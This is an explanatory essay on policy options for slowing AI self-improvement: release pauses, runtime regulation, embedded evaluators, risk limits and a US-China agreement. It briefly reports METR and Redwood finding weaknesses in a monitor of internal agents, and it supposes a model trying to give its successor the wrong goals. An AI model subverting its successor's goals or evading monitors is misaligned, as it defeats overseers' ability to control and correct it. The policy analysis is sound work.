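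A limit on release is the easiest to check, because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. Such a pause keeps the newest models from criminals and helps defenders if they get early access, as they did with Mythos Preview. It does not cover internal use, theft or other developers' open models. It can also make RSI harder for outsiders to follow, since the company's researchers may work for months with a model that nobody else has seen.

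Governments could instead regulate models while they run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to do this, such as checking customers' identities, monitoring requests and verifying which model a company is running. For 15 of them, it rates the necessary technology as already in use by at least one large provider. These ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second reviewer rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

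These methods work well only when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of them as adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself. Users who retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it, though a cloud provider can still cut off their access. Anyone who runs an open model on private hardware doesn't need a cloud provider, so limits on use would mainly restrain large operations, including any that automate AI research.

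| Restriction | Who must comply | What escapes | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | A few developers | Smaller runs, post-training, existing models | Chip records and site visits |
| AI's use in AI research | Companies with frontier models | Older models, disguised research | Logs of what models do, with auditors inside |
| Division of compute | Companies with large clusters | Research that needs few chips, data from outside firms | Full compute records |
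| Algorithm research | Potentially every researcher | Small or secret improvements | Publications, whistleblowers |
| Release | Developers that sell or publish models | Internal use and theft | Public observation |
| Running models at scale | Cloud companies and other large operators | Private copies of open models | Customer and usage records |

### What a second restriction adds

The main reason to combine restrictions is that developers respond to a restriction on one stage by working harder at another. If a law stopped large pre-training runs for 12 months, a developer might still make 40% to 70% of its usual progress, by the rough estimate from Anthropic's figures. At the midpoint of 55%, it would end the year 5.4 months behind its usual pace.

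Adding the nine-month rule on research use would slow the developer further. By METR's figures, AI supplies about 40% of current progress. If older models could provide half of that help, which is only a guess, research would run at 80% of its present speed. The developer would then make 44% of its usual progress (0.55 × 0.8) and end the year 6.7 months behind.

The rule would add much more than 1.3 months if post-training produced far better AI researchers during the freeze, as Larsen and colleagues fear. If those systems let the developer make 80% of its usual progress, the freeze alone would cause a delay of only 2.4 months. With the nine-month rule, the delay would stay close to 6.7 months, because most models finished during the freeze could not help with research until it was over.

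| What happens during a 12-month freeze | Delay from the freeze alone | Delay with the nine-month rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps research about as much as it does now | 5.4 months | 6.7 months |
| New post-trained models greatly speed up research | 2.4 months | About 6.7 months |

The second restriction is therefore mostly insurance against fast self-improvement. It does nothing about developers that neither rule covers.

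Some pairs of restrictions add less because both limit the same thing. AI Futures Project recommends choosing either minimum shares of compute or the nine-month rule, although it would allow a safety minimum alongside the nine-month rule. Other pairs can take less work to enforce together than separately. An auditor who reads a company's logs to check its training runs can use many of the same records to see which models its researchers are using.

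### Amodei's five principles and embedded evaluators

Amodei wants a law that covers several stages at once. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarizes its five principles:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
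- Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would observe a waiting period before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain levels of capability would need matching improvements in safety before companies could train or deploy them.

The law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with this and with Amodei's view that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes, even if it obeys the law.

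Several of the principles depend on the evaluators, because only someone inside the company can see whether its researchers respect the waiting period or whether a risk assessment matches the internal data. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Such advocacy does not oblige any company to admit evaluators, but it suggests that the idea has support in an administration that has otherwise dismissed calls for regulation.

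METR's work shows what evaluators can achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. That access covered pre-training, reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but that METR has not verified this.

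The same work shows how much evaluators without legal powers depend on the company. Anthropic could redact METR's findings and cancel a check. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize the redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A law could give evaluators a right to records, let them report to officials without redactions, and restrict them from taking jobs at companies they had recently examined. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report.

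### Limits on risk and rules for whole companies

AI Futures Project considers all these rules imperfect substitutes for a limit on risk itself. Under its preferred system, several independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set the maximum allowed risk. A company could move faster if it made its models safer, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even when they used ten times as much compute. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it would have to withdraw that model, whereas a speed limit would let the company continue slowly.

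The group's example limits each of three companies to a risk of roughly 1% a month. This is far from strict, since the combined risk would reach 40% over 17 months. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts. If the period lasted 30 months instead of 17 and every company stayed at its limit, the combined risk would rise to 60%. Slower development would help only if officials lowered the limit or companies stayed well below it. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem, but officials would have to divide the total among companies.

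The estimates would also be subjective. Companies would pressure assessors for favorable numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group accepts that fixed shares of compute are harder to abuse this way.

Most of these proposals regulate a company's conduct as a whole. Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration is similar because it concerns how fast the company is progressing, not what any one model can do. Such rules can cover unreleased models, small training runs and research. But a company might move its work to a contractor or subsidiary, so a law would have to treat organizations that share models, chips or results as a single organization.

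### Objections to broad restrictions

Broad rules would be expensive. A company forced to serve customers with 70% of its chips might not find enough customers at current prices, and investors might stop paying for data centers that could do little research. Supporters reply that companies would at least keep earning money, which they could not do if their chips stood idle. A law would also impose the cost on every major American competitor, so no company would have to risk its position by acting alone. If delays held back medical advances, the public would suffer a greater loss, which no rule on dividing compute would eliminate.

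Regulation could also protect the leading companies. If every company may use only 5% of its compute to improve AI, one with five times as many chips as its rival can still use five times as much compute for that research. Applying the rules only near the frontier would let smaller developers catch up, but they would then face the same limit. Governments could let smaller companies use a larger share of their compute for research, but this would slow AI progress less.

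Karpf objects that companies such as Anthropic are designing rules to suit themselves, and there is some evidence for this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examined a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill. Hashim argued that the draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

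Six weeks after that criticism, Amodei published an essay calling for outside testers with the power to block models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also warned in the essay that the public should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. The answer to Karpf is to have legislators write the rules and the government appoint the evaluators. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's lobbying will support a law as strong as the one Amodei called for.

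Antitrust law is a problem mainly for voluntary agreements. If competitors agree to slow development, courts may treat this as an illegal restraint of trade, even if their motive is safety. Each company can lawfully decide by itself to delay, as Anthropic says it did. A statute requiring all of them to wait would not depend on an agreement between them. Until legislators pass one, companies that want to coordinate need legal advice or guidance from regulators.

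Monitoring could also become intrusive. Ansari notes that checking individual requests to a model affects users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. For most of the limits on research, though, auditors need to watch the developer's staff and chips, not the public's conversations. They could check total customer traffic and examine a sample only when the totals looked suspicious. AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors whose memories the company could erase after each inspection. That might protect trade secrets, but both sides would have to trust them.

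### What an international agreement would have to cover

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover every stage at which one side could secretly gain an advantage. At a minimum, that means large training runs, post-training, and the use of AI in research, including in government laboratories. Limits on releases would not be enough, because each government could keep using its strongest models in private. The agreement would also need rules on publishing weights and protecting them from theft, since a copied model would let other countries skip the restricted stages.

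Company auditors would not satisfy a foreign government that suspected the companies' own government of helping them cheat. AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop inspection hardware now, such as devices that monitor a data center's network traffic. It also proposes modifying data centers so that their chips can run models but not train them. Inspectors would still have to watch where the outputs went, because running a model produces much of the material for reinforcement learning.

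Both governments would need an inventory of chips to find "dark compute," the group's term for clusters outside the agreement. The group thinks that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped. Training limits alone could not provide this assurance, because an unregistered cluster too small for a frontier training run might still run enough copies of an existing model to do valuable research.

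The agreement would also need terms for what happens if it collapses, since a country that withdrew could immediately switch all its spare chips to AI research. AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," a deterrent that would require both countries to trust that it would work. Slowing the growth in the number of chips would reduce the danger without such a threat, but would also leave less computing power for medicine, business and safety research.
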